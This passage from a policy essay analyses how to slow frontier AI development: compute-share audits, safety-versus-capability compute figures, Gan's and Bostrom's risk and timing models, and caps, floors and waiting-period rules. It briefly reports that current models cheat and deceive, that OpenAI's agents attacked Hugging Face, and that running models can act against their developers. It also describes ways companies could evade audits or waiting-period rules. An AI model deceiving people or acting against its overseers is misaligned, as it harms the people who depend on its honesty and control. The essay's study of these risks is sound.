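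The company then publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, its conversion ratios, an estimated error rate and any discrepancy the auditor could not resolve. The report also describes about 30 projects classified as something other than capability research, picked at random by the company in proportion to their compute. If a tenth of the compute classified this way were really going to capability research, there would be a 96 percent chance that at least one of the 30 projects came from that tenth (1 − 0.9^30). If it were a hundredth, the chance would be only 26 percent. In either case, a reader would still have to recognise the project from its description. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish through a channel where false reports are punished. They suggest starting with the safety framework that companies produce under SB 53, a Californian law on frontier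 AI, and moving later to something with real liability, such as financial disclosures.

Finally, an outside auditor verifies the report. As Lifland explains, the auditor must establish that the compute it can see was used as the company claims, and that there is no other compute.

Dean and Larsen count any work that has a positive effect on capability as capability research, however much it also improves safety. Under this rule, a training run that makes a model both more honest and better at mathematics counts entirely as capability research.

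Where there is doubt, Westover and Sheffield would rather count harmless work as capability research than let capability research pass as harmless. They want a definition under which cutting the compute for "capabilities activities" really slows AI progress, which still works when companies rename their projects to escape it, and which experts can apply without much disagreement. Counting everything an AI company does as capability work would meet all three requirements, but they prefer a narrower definition, partly so that companies can spend the remaining compute on safety.

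The rule could hold back some of the most valuable safety work. If a regulator capped capability compute, a safety team whose methods also improved the product would have to compete for chips with the people training the next model, and it might lose. A team whose methods improved only safety would not face this competition. But if the rule gave credit for partial safety benefits, every capability team would have an incentive to find some in its own work.

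Dean and Larsen illustrate a disclosure with this example, which doesn't describe any actual company:

| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---|
| Serving customers, with no effect on training | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the results feeding back into training | 2% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
| Capability research and development | 64% |
| Research and development with minimal effect on capability | 4% |
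| Idle | 7% |

Capability work takes 66 percent of compute because the total includes customer use that helps train models. It also includes models run inside the company for capability research, such as an AI agent that writes training code. The ratio of capability to safety compute depends heavily on what counts as safety. It is about 16 to 1 if safety includes only the 4 percent used for research with minimal effect on capability, and about 8 to 1 if it also includes the misuse classifiers, which are safeguards already in use rather than research. Some of the 4 percent may not be safety research at all, since a narrow product improvement could also have little effect on general capability.

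Dean and Larsen don't think the basic procedure is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a company under pressure would have strong reasons to get around it. Staff might classify their own work generously without lying, some compute might go uncounted, and executives might not know what their subordinates were doing. Dean and Larsen estimate that with additional measures, auditors could keep the error to about 6 percent even if the company tried to mislead them. That error is tolerable for a capability share of 66 percent but much less so for a safety share of 4 percent. Even if it is only 6 percent of the capability figure, it comes to about four points of total compute, as much as all the low-capability research. Such an audit could therefore support a cap on capability compute much better than a guaranteed minimum for safety.

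Auditors can also check what chips are doing more easily than what the work is for. The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its scientific advisers, lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things outsiders can verify now or soon. Its example of allocation is the split between training a model and running it. The split between safety and capability research is harder to check, because a safety experiment and a capability experiment can both involve training the same model on the same chips.

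### What developers have published

In September 2026, Anthropic published figures on its research compute in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that safety work used about 6 percent of the company's research and development compute in the week of 13 to 20 July. AI-driven research and development used about 12 percent. The two figures divide the same compute in different ways and could overlap, since an AI agent can run a safety experiment.

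Both figures are shares of research compute, which excludes the chips that serve customers. On the same basis, research with minimal effect on capability also gets about 6 percent in Dean and Larsen's example, or 4 of the 68 points that go to research. Gan's full-speed lab uses 5 percent of all compute for safety and 50 percent for capability research, so safety gets about 9 percent of its research compute. These sources may not separate safety from capability research in the same way, and Anthropic's share might well be lower under Dean and Larsen's rule on dual-effect work.

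A single week is also a short sample. If a large training run had doubled capability compute that week, the safety share would have dropped from 6 percent to about 3 percent, even with no change in safety compute.

Anthropic cautions against treating the share as a measure of its total effort on safety. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports the company as saying that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model. That is plausible, since twenty people reading transcripts for signs of deception may learn a great deal while using few chips. An outsider therefore can't tell from the compute share whether a company is neglecting safety or doing good safety research that needs little compute. Knowing how many researchers work on safety and what they have found would help.

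Anthropic made the estimate itself, but it plans to have such figures monitored by outside evaluators of the kind Amodei proposed. An earlier study by METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of AI models, suggests what the public might see. METR examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. The company wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster, which is a respectable motive for anyone who favours slowing down, but readers had to take much of the assessment on trust. An audit of compute could have the same problem, because explaining convincingly why a project is safety research may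 require describing the project.

For other developers, outside estimates are a partial substitute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five of the largest, including OpenAI, use for research, training and inference (running finished models). It has no separate category for safety, so the estimates indicate how much compute a company uses for research but not how it divides that research between safety and capability.

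Even a small share of spending can be a large sum. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If research took 68 percent of that, as in Dean and Larsen's example, and safety took 6 percent of the research, spending on safety compute would have been about $400 million in three months. That is close to the $433 million that Anthropic spent on all its compute and infrastructure in 2023. If the shares stayed constant and total spending kept quadrupling every year, safety spending would quadruple too, and so would the gap between it and capability spending.

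## When extra time reduces the risk

Whether slowing down makes people safer depends on what safety researchers achieve in the extra months. Slowing down also prolongs existing dangers, including any from AI models already running.

### The danger of waiting and the danger of moving on

State risk, such as the risk from asteroids, builds up over time. Step risk comes from making a transition, such as building the first superintelligence, no matter how long people wait before making it.

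McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, roughly estimated how delaying superintelligence would change the risk from AI and the risk from other sources. McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would reduce that chance by about one percentage point. Natural disasters such as asteroids and supervolcanoes add only about 0.0001 percentage points a year, so if they were the only other danger, a year's delay would remove ten thousand times as much risk as it added. Wars and new weapons are much more dangerous than asteroids, so whether delay reduces total risk depends on how the risk they add each year compares with the reduction in AI risk.

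AI also creates its own state risk. Gan counts the danger of operating the current model as one, because the model has more chances to act against its developers' intentions the longer it runs. A lab that slows down makes the same advances over more months, so it runs each dangerous model for longer.

A hazard is the rate at which catastrophe arrives if it has not happened yet. Hazards add up over time, and a total hazard *H* gives a 1 − e^(−*H*) probability of catastrophe. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lab reaches superintelligence in ten steps with a hazard of 0.02 each, and that running its models adds 0.005 a month. Over twelve months the total is 0.20 + 0.06 = 0.26, a 23 percent chance of catastrophe. Over twenty-four months it is 0.20 + 0.12 = 0.32, or 27 percent. Going slower therefore increases the risk unless safety researchers use the second year to reduce the hazards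 enough to offset the added time. If their work halves every hazard, the total falls to 0.16 and the chance of catastrophe to 15 percent.

The example assumes that a step is equally dangerous at any speed. If engineers in a hurry skip checks, slowing down also makes each step less dangerous, even if nobody makes a safety discovery.

### How much a month of safety research is worth

In Gan's model, the monthly hazard of irreversibly losing control of AI is

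λ = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × *v*] × e^(−*S*)

*F* is capability, from 0 (AI that fully automates software engineering) to 1 (AI that dominates top experts at virtually everything). *h* is the state hazard of running a model at that level, *k* is the step hazard of each unit of progress, and *v* is the speed of progress. Halving *v* halves the monthly step hazard, but the lab then takes twice as many months to make the same progress, so the total step hazard stays the same.

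*S* is the lab's stock of safety knowledge. Each increase of 0.69 in *S* halves all later hazard, both from running models and from building stronger ones. In this model, safety productivity (how much a given amount of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe) determines how fast *S* grows.

Gan assumes that a month of research at a lab's usual safety share, 5 percent of compute, removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. At that rate, the hazard halves in about eight months. Moving all compute to safety gives researchers 20 times as much, but they learn only 2.7 times as fast because extra compute has diminishing returns and some of what they learn needs no dedicated compute. Halving the hazard then takes 2.9 months.

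Gan derived the 8.3 percent from a judgment by the AI Futures Project, not from a measurement. The Project judged that the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 40 percent if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan treated that as a twelve-month pause at the start, worked out how productive safety research must be to produce the same fall, and called the result the fitted productivity. A 75 percent chance corresponds to a total hazard of 1.386. A year of research cuts this to 0.493, and running the existing model for that year adds 0.018. The sum is 0.511, which corresponds to a 40 percent chance.

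Waiting adds so little risk in that calculation because the first model is not very dangerous. In general, a month's pause reduces the risk if *mA* is greater than *w*, where *m* is the knowledge gained in the month, *A* is the hazard still ahead and *w* is the monthly hazard during the pause. Near the end of development, *w* is large and *A* is small, since the lab is already running a dangerous model and has few steps left that the new knowledge could make safer. If a lab in Gan's scenario keeps safety research at its usual share, a pause that begins after about month 16 of the 18 makes catastrophe more likely.

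If safety research achieves nothing, slowing development adds danger. Under that assumption, capping capability compute in Gan's scenario so that development takes 30 months instead of 18 raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. But a complete one-year pause at the start lowers the chance by 4.7 points, even without any safety progress, because the lab's compute keeps growing during the pause. The lab then gets through the dangerous later stages faster and spends less time running each model.

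Gan warns that this result would weaken or reverse if danger grew more than proportionally with speed, which is the overhang worry about pauses. But the same assumption would strengthen the case for slowing down steadily, because it would make hurried steps more dangerous than slow ones.

### A limit on danger and a limit on delay

Gan then asks whether a regulator could make two promises at once. The first is to keep the combined hazard from three leading companies at or below 0.0492 a month, which is a little under a 5 percent chance of catastrophe each month. The second is to delay no level of capability by more than twelve months. The limit is twelve months because the AI Futures Project estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up.

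Without any safety knowledge, the last model in the scenario would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, enough to cause a catastrophe after eleven days on average. That hazard is about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers have to halve it 5.8 times. This takes at least 17.2 months with every chip working on safety. The lab has 30 months, which is the 18 it would take at full speed plus the 12 months of permitted delay. If safety research is less than 0.57 times (17.2/30) as productive as Gan's fitted value, no policy can meet both the hazard ceiling and the deadline. Pausing at a different time would not help, because researchers could not learn enough before the deadline.

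Even 0.57 is too generous, since a lab that spent all 30 months on safety would never build the last model. Gan therefore looked for a policy that could work, and calls it "learn-then-replay". For twelve months the lab puts all its compute into safety research and leaves its models as they are. Then it develops them on its original full-speed schedule, one year late. The lab's compute quadruples in that year, so capability research that would have taken half of its compute a year earlier now takes an eighth, which leaves seven eighths for safety research.

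Learn-then-replay meets both conditions if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as the fitted value. At that productivity, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. At the fitted productivity, learn-then-replay reduces the chance to 2 percent. If the true productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69 times the fitted value, another policy might meet both conditions, but Gan has neither found one nor ruled one out.

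Under the guarantee, customers get nothing from the lab for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value of its services over five years. Better evidence about the productivity of safety research would reduce these losses. A regulator who could rule out any productivity below the fitted value could let the lab learn for only 7.5 months and then reserve 39 percent of its compute for customers. Customers would then lose 4.1 percent of the value over five years, but the chance of catastrophe could still be as high as 8 percent.

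Learn-then-replay relies heavily on early lessons still working in later models. If half of what researchers learn stops being useful as capability rises, the policy needs safety research to be more productive than the fitted value. Pachocki's doubts about whether today's fixes will work in stronger models are a direct objection to the policy. Compute in the model also keeps growing whatever the lab does, but a real company with no customers for 30 months would have trouble paying for new chips.

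The hazard ceiling alone does little to limit the total risk. A lab that stayed at the ceiling of 0.0492 a month for 30 months would have a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, slightly higher than in Gan's full-speed scenario. Learn-then-replay is much safer because its hazard stays far below the ceiling until near the end.

### If the danger is smaller than 75 percent

The 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed is an assumption, and other people's figures are much lower. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25 percent by 2100, and surveys in which the median AI researcher gave 5 to 10 percent. These figures cover different events and periods, so they can't directly replace the 75 percent, but they give some idea of the range.

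If a regulator tightens the ceiling in proportion to the lower risk, Gan's productivity thresholds of 0.57 and 0.69 stay the same. If the ceiling stays at 0.0492 a month, the ceiling becomes much easier to meet. The top row of this table is Gan's scenario, and the other rows are the same scenario with all hazards scaled down to match a lower starting figure.

| Assumed chance of catastrophe at full speed | Least learning time to meet the ceiling | Least productivity, relative to the fitted value | Chance left after learn-then-replay |
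|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 17.2 months | 0.57 | 8% |
| 25% | 10.5 months | 0.35 | about 2% |
| 10% | 6.2 months | 0.21 | 0.6% |
| 5% | 3.2 months | 0.11 | 0.3% |

In the bottom row the lab would not need to slow down, because the safety knowledge it builds at full speed would keep it just under the ceiling. The benefit of a year's delay shrinks from 67 percentage points in the top row to fewer than 5 in the bottom, while customers lose just as much. Reducing the chance of an irreversible catastrophe by almost 5 points could still be worth a great deal, but someone who starts from a 5 percent chance has much less reason to accept the losses from a delay than someone who starts from 75 percent.

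### Bostrom's case for hurrying and then pausing

Gan measures the harm from delay in lost services, while Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, measures it in deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that went well might cure the diseases that kill most of them. Bostrom therefore compares building superintelligence to heart surgery rather than to Russian roulette. The patient may die in surgery but will certainly die without it, and may do better to wait a while for a more skilful surgeon.

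The paper considers only people alive today and asks what would give them the longest and best lives. Bostrom assumes they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If superintelligence goes well, he assumes medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy twenty-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Suppose the only choice is between launching now, with a chance *x* of killing everyone, and never launching. Launching gives the longer expected life if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which means *x* must be below about 97 percent. This threshold is so high almost entirely because of the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the highest acceptable risk would be about 33 percent.

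People can also choose to launch later. Let *p* be the chance that a launch today kills everyone, and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces that chance. The yearly death rate is *m*₀ = 1/40 before the launch and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. Bostrom finds that the best wait, in years, is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

and that people should launch at once if this is negative. Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and safety work cuts it by a tenth each year. The first year of waiting removes 5 percentage points of risk, while about 2.5 percent of people die before they can benefit. Waiting is clearly worthwhile at that stage, but each further year removes less risk. After 9.4 years the risk is down to about 19 percent, and from then on waiting costs more life than it saves.

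*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best wait for many such combinations, including these:

| Yearly cut in risk from safety work | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
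| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A short wait is enough when safety work is very productive. If safety work achieves almost nothing, waiting mainly leads to more deaths. Long waits make sense only when the productivity of safety work is between these extremes and the risk starts high.

Bostrom describes this pattern as robust, and it is when safety progress is fast. When progress is slow, people's preferences can completely change the best launch time. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 1 percent a year, the best choice under the basic formula is to launch now. If people value each future year 3 percent less than the one before, the best wait becomes 29 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life today, launching now is best again. If people are moderately cautious about gambling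 with their lives as well, the best wait is 4.4 years.

A more detailed version with two stages leads to the advice to hurry first. In the first stage, before general AI exists, researchers can study only weaker systems. In the second, after developers have built it but before they deploy it widely, researchers can study it directly and use it to help with their work. Bostrom expects this to bring a burst of safety progress. In his scenarios, safety work then cuts the risk by 70 percent a year for about four months, 25 percent a year for the following year, and 5 or 10 percent a year after that.

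In one of Bostrom's scenarios, general AI is five years away, safety work reduces the risk by 5 percent a year until then, and a launch today would have a 50 percent chance of killing everyone. He calculates that the best pause between building the system and launching it is 1.3 years. If people could also build the system sooner, he finds it would be best to build it at once and still pause for 1.3 years, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The risk at launch would then be 26 percent and 3 percent of people would have died waiting, so a person alive today would have about a 72 percent chance of surviving the launch. On the original schedule, the risk at launch would be only 20 percent, but 15 percent of people would have died before it, lowering that chance to about 68 percent.

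Someone who also cares about future generations would choose the slower schedule. Hurrying gives more people alive today a very long life, but it raises the chance of human extinction from 20 to 26 percent. In a preface to the online version, Bostrom writes that he had also planned to analyse which timing would minimise existential risk, but set this aside and may never do it. He also warns that the paper leaves out important factors and does not settle which timing is best overall. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, had already noticed that people who care only about their own survival should accept larger gambles than humanity as a whole. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, treats Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

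Better medicine would also weaken the case for haste. Bostrom accepts that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90 percent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years to launch superintelligence. He does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, although his main result depends on people continuing to die at today's rate.

Gan's results give less support to a late pause. If every month of safety research is equally productive and its lessons last, the best time to pause in Gan's scenario is at the start. Pausing later becomes clearly better only if safety research triples in productivity as models improve and half the early lessons fade. Even then, starting a year's pause in month 9 instead of month 0 lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 30 to 27 percent.

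Much of the difference comes from whether a finished but undeployed system can do harm. In Bostrom's models, the danger from AI comes at launch, so developers can safely study the system for as long as they like. Gan's labs are in danger whenever they run a powerful model, most of all near the end. A long pause just before deployment is therefore safe only if developers can reliably contain a system they do not yet know how to control. Bostrom does consider the case where the world becomes more dangerous in general once such systems exist. If the ordinary death rate doubles at that point, the best pause in the five-year scenario, with a 20 percent initial risk, falls from about nine months to less than four.

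Safety tests would let developers adjust the length of the pause to the results, assuming they will accept a bad one. In the five-year scenario, starting from complete uncertainty about how dangerous the system is, the best pause without tests is 1.3 years and leaves a 20 percent risk. With tests, the average pause is 3.2 years and the risk is 17 percent, because developers launch earlier when the system keeps passing and hold it back when it fails.

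Bostrom does not think the calculations justify any particular policy, because real pauses can go wrong. A government might exempt military projects, or a temporary ban might become permanent. A pause that comes too early could seem pointless and leave people unwilling to pause again when it would do more good.

### Whether a year or two is enough

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on dangers from powerful technologies, published an open letter calling on all AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The signatories, who included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, wanted developers to use the time to agree on safety rules that independent experts would audit. They also wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused to pause, but the labs carried on training.

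Amodei wrote in September 2026 that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because it was unclear what anyone would do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive people in any significant way. He compares studying their alignment to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do cheat and deceive, so researchers can study these faults directly. Amodei believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spend it on alignment.

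Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, so he did not regard the attack as one company's failure and thought every frontier developer should behave as if its own agents had carried it out.

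His objection to a pause in 2023 applies more strongly to technical research than to the rest of what the letter asked for. Legislators and auditors could have started writing rules without a capable model to study. For alignment researchers, though, a pause before useful models existed would mainly have moved the whole schedule back by six months. Slowing down now would give them more time between the first models worth studying and the first that could do irreversible harm, which the earlier pause would not have done.

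The AI Futures Project agrees that developers should slow down, but thinks a year or two is far too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. Lifland does not believe researchers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI speeding up their work. A slowdown that long would probably need an agreement with China, because the American lead over China is much shorter.

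Amodei and Lifland differ partly over safety productivity, and Gan's formula for a pause shows how much depends on it. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent without a pause. The lab stops at the beginning of Gan's scenario, moves its capability compute to safety research, and later continues along the same path. Ignoring rivals, the chance of catastrophe after pauses of different lengths would be:

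| Safety productivity | One-year pause | Two-year pause | Five-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted value | 15% | 3% | 1% |
| A quarter of it | 56% | 39% | 12% |
| A tenth of it | 68% | 61% | 42% |

At the fitted value, two extra years would achieve most of what Amodei hopes for. At a quarter of that value, the lab would need about four and a half years to match what one year achieves at the fitted value. At a tenth, the danger would still be enormous even with five years. Nobody has measured which row is closest to the truth. Even a very long pause leaves some risk in every row, because the lab is still running its existing model.

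Amodei's proposals might not provide even the year or two of extra time he wants. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that the shorter waiting period he suggests for new models, 60 days, would delay superintelligence by about four months.

Lifland would rather pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have American developers resume as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are great, and he thinks AI can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever believed otherwise.

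Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to someone driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. Slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour does not move the edge, so Häggström wants the driver to stop. But a slower car needs less distance to brake, which could save a driver who can see a few metres ahead. For AI developers, seeing ahead would mean having tests that reveal a model is dangerous while they can still hold it back.

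## Rules on compute shares and waiting periods

A government could slow capability research by restricting its inputs, without first settling how dangerous any model is. It could reserve chips for other work, limit the share of compute that capability research may use, or make developers wait before they use a new model to develop its successors. Gan distinguishes a promise to keep to fixed compute shares from a promise to keep risk below a ceiling. Auditors can confirm that a lab kept to its shares, but keeping to them doesn't prevent the lab from building something dangerous.

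### Reserving compute for safety

Early proposals set a minimum share for safety. Gan recounts that OpenAI pledged in 2023 to devote a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence, over four years. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and co-authors called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. A third is more than five times the 6 percent of research compute that Anthropic estimated for its safety work in July 2026. But a budget also covers salaries, and ethical use is broader than safety research.

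OpenAI's pledge was smaller than it sounds because it referred to a fixed stock of chips. If a company's compute doubles every year, a fifth of its 2023 stock is a fortieth of what it has in 2026, even if safety researchers use that fifth continuously. A minimum set as a share of current compute grows with the company's total.

*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, a LessWrong post by ptd (2026), proposes that companies commit at least 25 percent of their compute to safety, but only once models reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score for general capability. GPT-6 Astra scores 169, and the AI Futures Project's model puts AI that dominates top experts at about 210. The 25 percent figure comes from nuclear power, where safety often accounts for 20 to 30 percent of a plant's capital cost. The author admits that the proposal is far too little but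 defends it as something companies might accept.

The AI Futures Project proposed much stricter minimums in August 2026. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave the example of a rule requiring each frontier developer to use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve customers and at least 25 percent for safety research that it publishes. This would severely limit capability research by leaving at most 5 percent for everything else. The group had spent only about a week on its ideas, and wanted the government to adjust the percentages as it measured how fast capability was rising.

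The publication requirement avoids the problem of deciding which projects count as safety research. A company would have to publish all the code and results produced with its safety compute, with limited exceptions. It would gain little by passing off capability research as safety research, since competitors would get the results too, and outsiders could spot flagrant cases. But genuine safety research sometimes produces methods that make models more capable, and publication would give those methods to everyone, including foreign developers the rule does not bind. Some safety results are also dangerous to publish, such as a list of ways to get past a misuse filter, so a lot would depend on what the rule exempts.

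In Gan's model, compute has diminishing returns for safety research, so raising safety's share of compute from 5 to 25 percent makes safety researchers learn only about 62 percent faster.

### Capping capability research

In November, Dean and Larsen proposed directly limiting the share of compute that goes to capability work. In their example, a company cuts this share from 66 to 20 percent. Of the 46 points freed, 32 go to serving customers, 7 to classifiers that check for misuse, and 7 to research with minimal effect on capability, which rises from 4 to 11 percent. The split is only an illustration. A company could obey the cap and sell all the freed compute to customers, which would give safety researchers more time but no additional compute.

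Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (very fast progress driven by AI doing AI research) by about a year. They want governments to use that year to adopt a more durable policy.

Growth in total compute affects a floor and a cap differently. Suppose a lab starts with 100 units of compute and its total quadruples in a year, the rate Gan assumes. The figures in this table are invented.

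| Situation | Capability research | Customers | Safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 | 35 | 5 |
| A year later, no rule | 240 | 140 | 20 |
| A year later, 25% safety floor, met from customers' share | 240 | 60 | 100 |
| A year later, 15% capability cap, freed compute to customers | 60 | 320 | 20 |
| A year later, both rules | 60 | 240 | 100 |

With the floor alone, safety researchers have twenty times the compute they started with, and capability researchers lose nothing. With the cap, capability researchers still have their original 60 units after a year. In the second year, though, the lab's total reaches 1,600 units, so the 15 percent cap allows them 240. Without the rule, they would have had that much a year earlier. The cap therefore delays the growth of capability compute by one year, and the delay stays the same after that. To hold capability compute at 60 units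 for a second year, the regulator would have to lower the cap to 3.75 percent.

In Gan's model, halving capability research's share of compute delays the end of an 18-month schedule by 4.1 months. The delay would be 7.5 months if compute did not grow.

Gan's equations also allow a rough check on Dean and Larsen's estimate. Suppose a lab that gives 66 percent of its compute to capability research would take 18 months to make a given amount of progress. If it cut that share to 15 percent, it would work at a little under half its former pace for any given amount of total compute, and finish about nine months late. Cutting the share to the 5 percent that the August floors leave would make it about 17 months late. The agreement is loose because the two groups measure different stretches of progress, but a delay of around a year is at least plausible if extra compute speeds up research as weakly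 as Gan assumes.

A cap on compute should slow AI progress more as AI takes over more of the research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which progress on AI software is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Labour is the people and AI agents who think up and write experiments, and compute is what runs the experiments. If a cap cuts experiment compute to a quarter and leaves labour unchanged, progress falls to 54 percent of its former rate. But AI agents also need chips, which count towards the cap. If labour falls to a quarter as well, progress also falls to a quarter.

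METR estimates that AI accounts for 80 percent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Some of that acceleration comes from the extra compute that a company has good reason to buy when its researchers become more productive. Counting the compute's contribution separately lowers AI's share to less than half, and Tadepalli takes this as a reason to restrict research compute.

### Who should give up the compute

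Extra safety compute has to come from customers or from capability research, and Gan compares the two by how much service customers lose per unit of danger removed. Taking it from capability research also gives safety researchers more months to learn before each new level of capability, so in the model it removes 25 percent more danger than taking it from customers. Customers lose out later instead, because they wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research will free up once it reaches its goal.

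Which source gives more safety for a given loss of service depends on how many of those chips can go straight to serving customers when the lab finishes. If all of them can, finishing early is valuable, and taking compute from customers gives about a third more safety. If none can, perhaps because the company built those data centres for training, taking it from capability research gives more safety by about the same margin. Gan finds that the two sources are equal when customers could use 63.5 percent of the lab's compute after it finishes.

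In the main scenario, customers may lose 11.5 percent of the service they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months' worth. Raising the safety share from 5 to nearly 15 percent for the whole period, with all the extra compute taken from customers, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. Concentrating the same loss of service early lowers it to 51 percent. Safety research then starts with more than a third of all compute and falls back to 5 percent by the halfway point in capability. This works better because early lessons protect more of the later work, and because customers miss less while the lab still has few chips and weaker models. If the chance at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the early approach lowers it to 14 percent.

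Larger sacrifices change who should pay. Each further chip taken from customers hurts them more than the last, so the lab does better to slow capability research as well. These are the lowest chances of catastrophe that Gan found, starting from 75 percent:

| Service customers lose | Only customers pay | Research may also pay, and its chips can later serve customers | Research may also pay, but its chips cannot |
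|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 50.1% |
| 34.5% | 36.0% | 33.9% | 28.2% |
| 69.1% | 30.0% | 21.1% | 14.5% |

The current size of the research budget also matters. A lab that already gives capability research more than 64 percent of its compute loses little time by trimming it, and Gan finds that the cut should then come from research, however much compute customers can use. Anthropic spent at least 62 percent of its compute budget on something other than paying customers in 2025, and at least 73 percent in the first half of 2026. Some of that spending went to free users or safety work, so capability research's share could still be under 64 percent. Gan nevertheless reads the 2026 accounts as a reason to slow capability work instead of taking more compute from customers, who already want more than the company can supply.

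These percentages describe one imagined lab and are not forecasts. The lab's supply of chips doubles every six months whatever it does, and Gan had to assume how its customers value extra compute. If safety research is less than about a sixth as productive as in the main scenario, taking compute from capability research removes less danger than taking it from customers, because the lab then runs dangerous models for longer without learning much. In the model, the danger also ends once the lab reaches its goal. When Gan let the danger continue in one test, a constant safety share that took the same 11.5 percent from customers left a 99 percent chance of catastrophe.

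### Waiting before a new model does research

Amodei prefers a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. In a passage Lifland quotes, Amodei tries to distinguish routine uses of AI, such as writing code to filter data, from a model building its successor with no human involvement or understanding. He proposes that developers who train a significantly more capable model wait 60 to 90 days before using it to make future frontier models more capable. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

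A three-month wait delays progress by less than three months because researchers keep working with their older models. Suppose a lab's research speeds up by 50 percent with each generation of models, and the next generation would take eight months with the newest model's help. During the wait, the lab works at two thirds of that speed and does two months' worth of work, so it finishes one month late. The two generations after that also lose a month each. The wait slows the lab proportionally more when progress is faster, because a one-month delay adds an eighth to an eight-month generation but more than a quarter to one that takes three and a half months.

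The AI Futures Project used its own model of AI progress to estimate the proposal's effects. Lifland reports that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians with wide uncertainty. They are based on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI model. Gould and Bostock's estimate of about four months for a 60-day wait falls in the same range.

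The assumption about small improvements matters because Amodei's version of the rule applies only to models with "significantly greater capabilities". If a lab releases ten updates, each 5 percent better than the last by some measure, the tenth is 63 percent better than the original model, yet perhaps none of the ten steps was significant. To cover such a series, the rule would need to compare each model with the last one that completed its waiting period.

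A company could also get around a rule that covers only internal use by releasing the new model to the public at once and having its researchers use the public version, or by having them use a competitor's model. Lifland points out that inspectors would have to check the company's own chips and also make sure that nobody was doing capability research through outside services and bringing the results back in.

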